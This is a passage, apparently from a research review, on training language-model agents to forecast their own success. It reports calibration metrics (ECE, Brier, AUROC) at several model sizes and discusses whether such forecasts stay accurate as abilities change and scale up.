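ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, but this is less impressive than it looks because only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, at best 0.010 better than the 0.054 they would have received by always forecasting 5.7%.

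Hathidara repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter agent. AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, a gain of 0.032 (95% interval −0.016 to 0.073). In the closest comparison at 7 billion parameters, over all steps and with the same reward, AUROC rose by 0.058 (interval 0.014 to 0.103). The intervals overlap and the larger agent's includes zero, so the larger agent may have gained as much as the smaller one, less, or nothing.

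### Changing abilities and larger models

A trained forecast can become outdated. Suppose a model learns to forecast a 30% chance of success on a type of programming task, and further training raises its success rate to 80%. The forecast should rise too if the model learned to base it on some internal sign of its ability, but it will stay near 30% if the model only memorised that such tasks usually go badly.

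Training forecasts and abilities together reduces this risk. CALIBER recalculates the success rate from the model's latest attempts, and Damani and colleagues suggest that tracking a changing target may make confidence more robust. Ma and colleagues found that calibration training worked less well when the responses didn't come from the current model, with an ECE of 0.223 instead of 0.128. But none of these experiments trained a model to forecast, improved its abilities without further forecast training, and then tested the forecasts again. In the experiment with invented facts, the model learned the facts before it learned to forecast.

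The experiments are also well below frontier scale. The largest model has 30 billion parameters, and its in-advance forecasts were the least successful. Compute may be one obstacle to larger experiments. CALIBER's forecast target requires 32 attempts at every training problem, which is practical for short mathematics questions but not for thousands of tasks that each take an agent several hours. Scoring each forecast against a single outcome would take much less compute but would be noisier.
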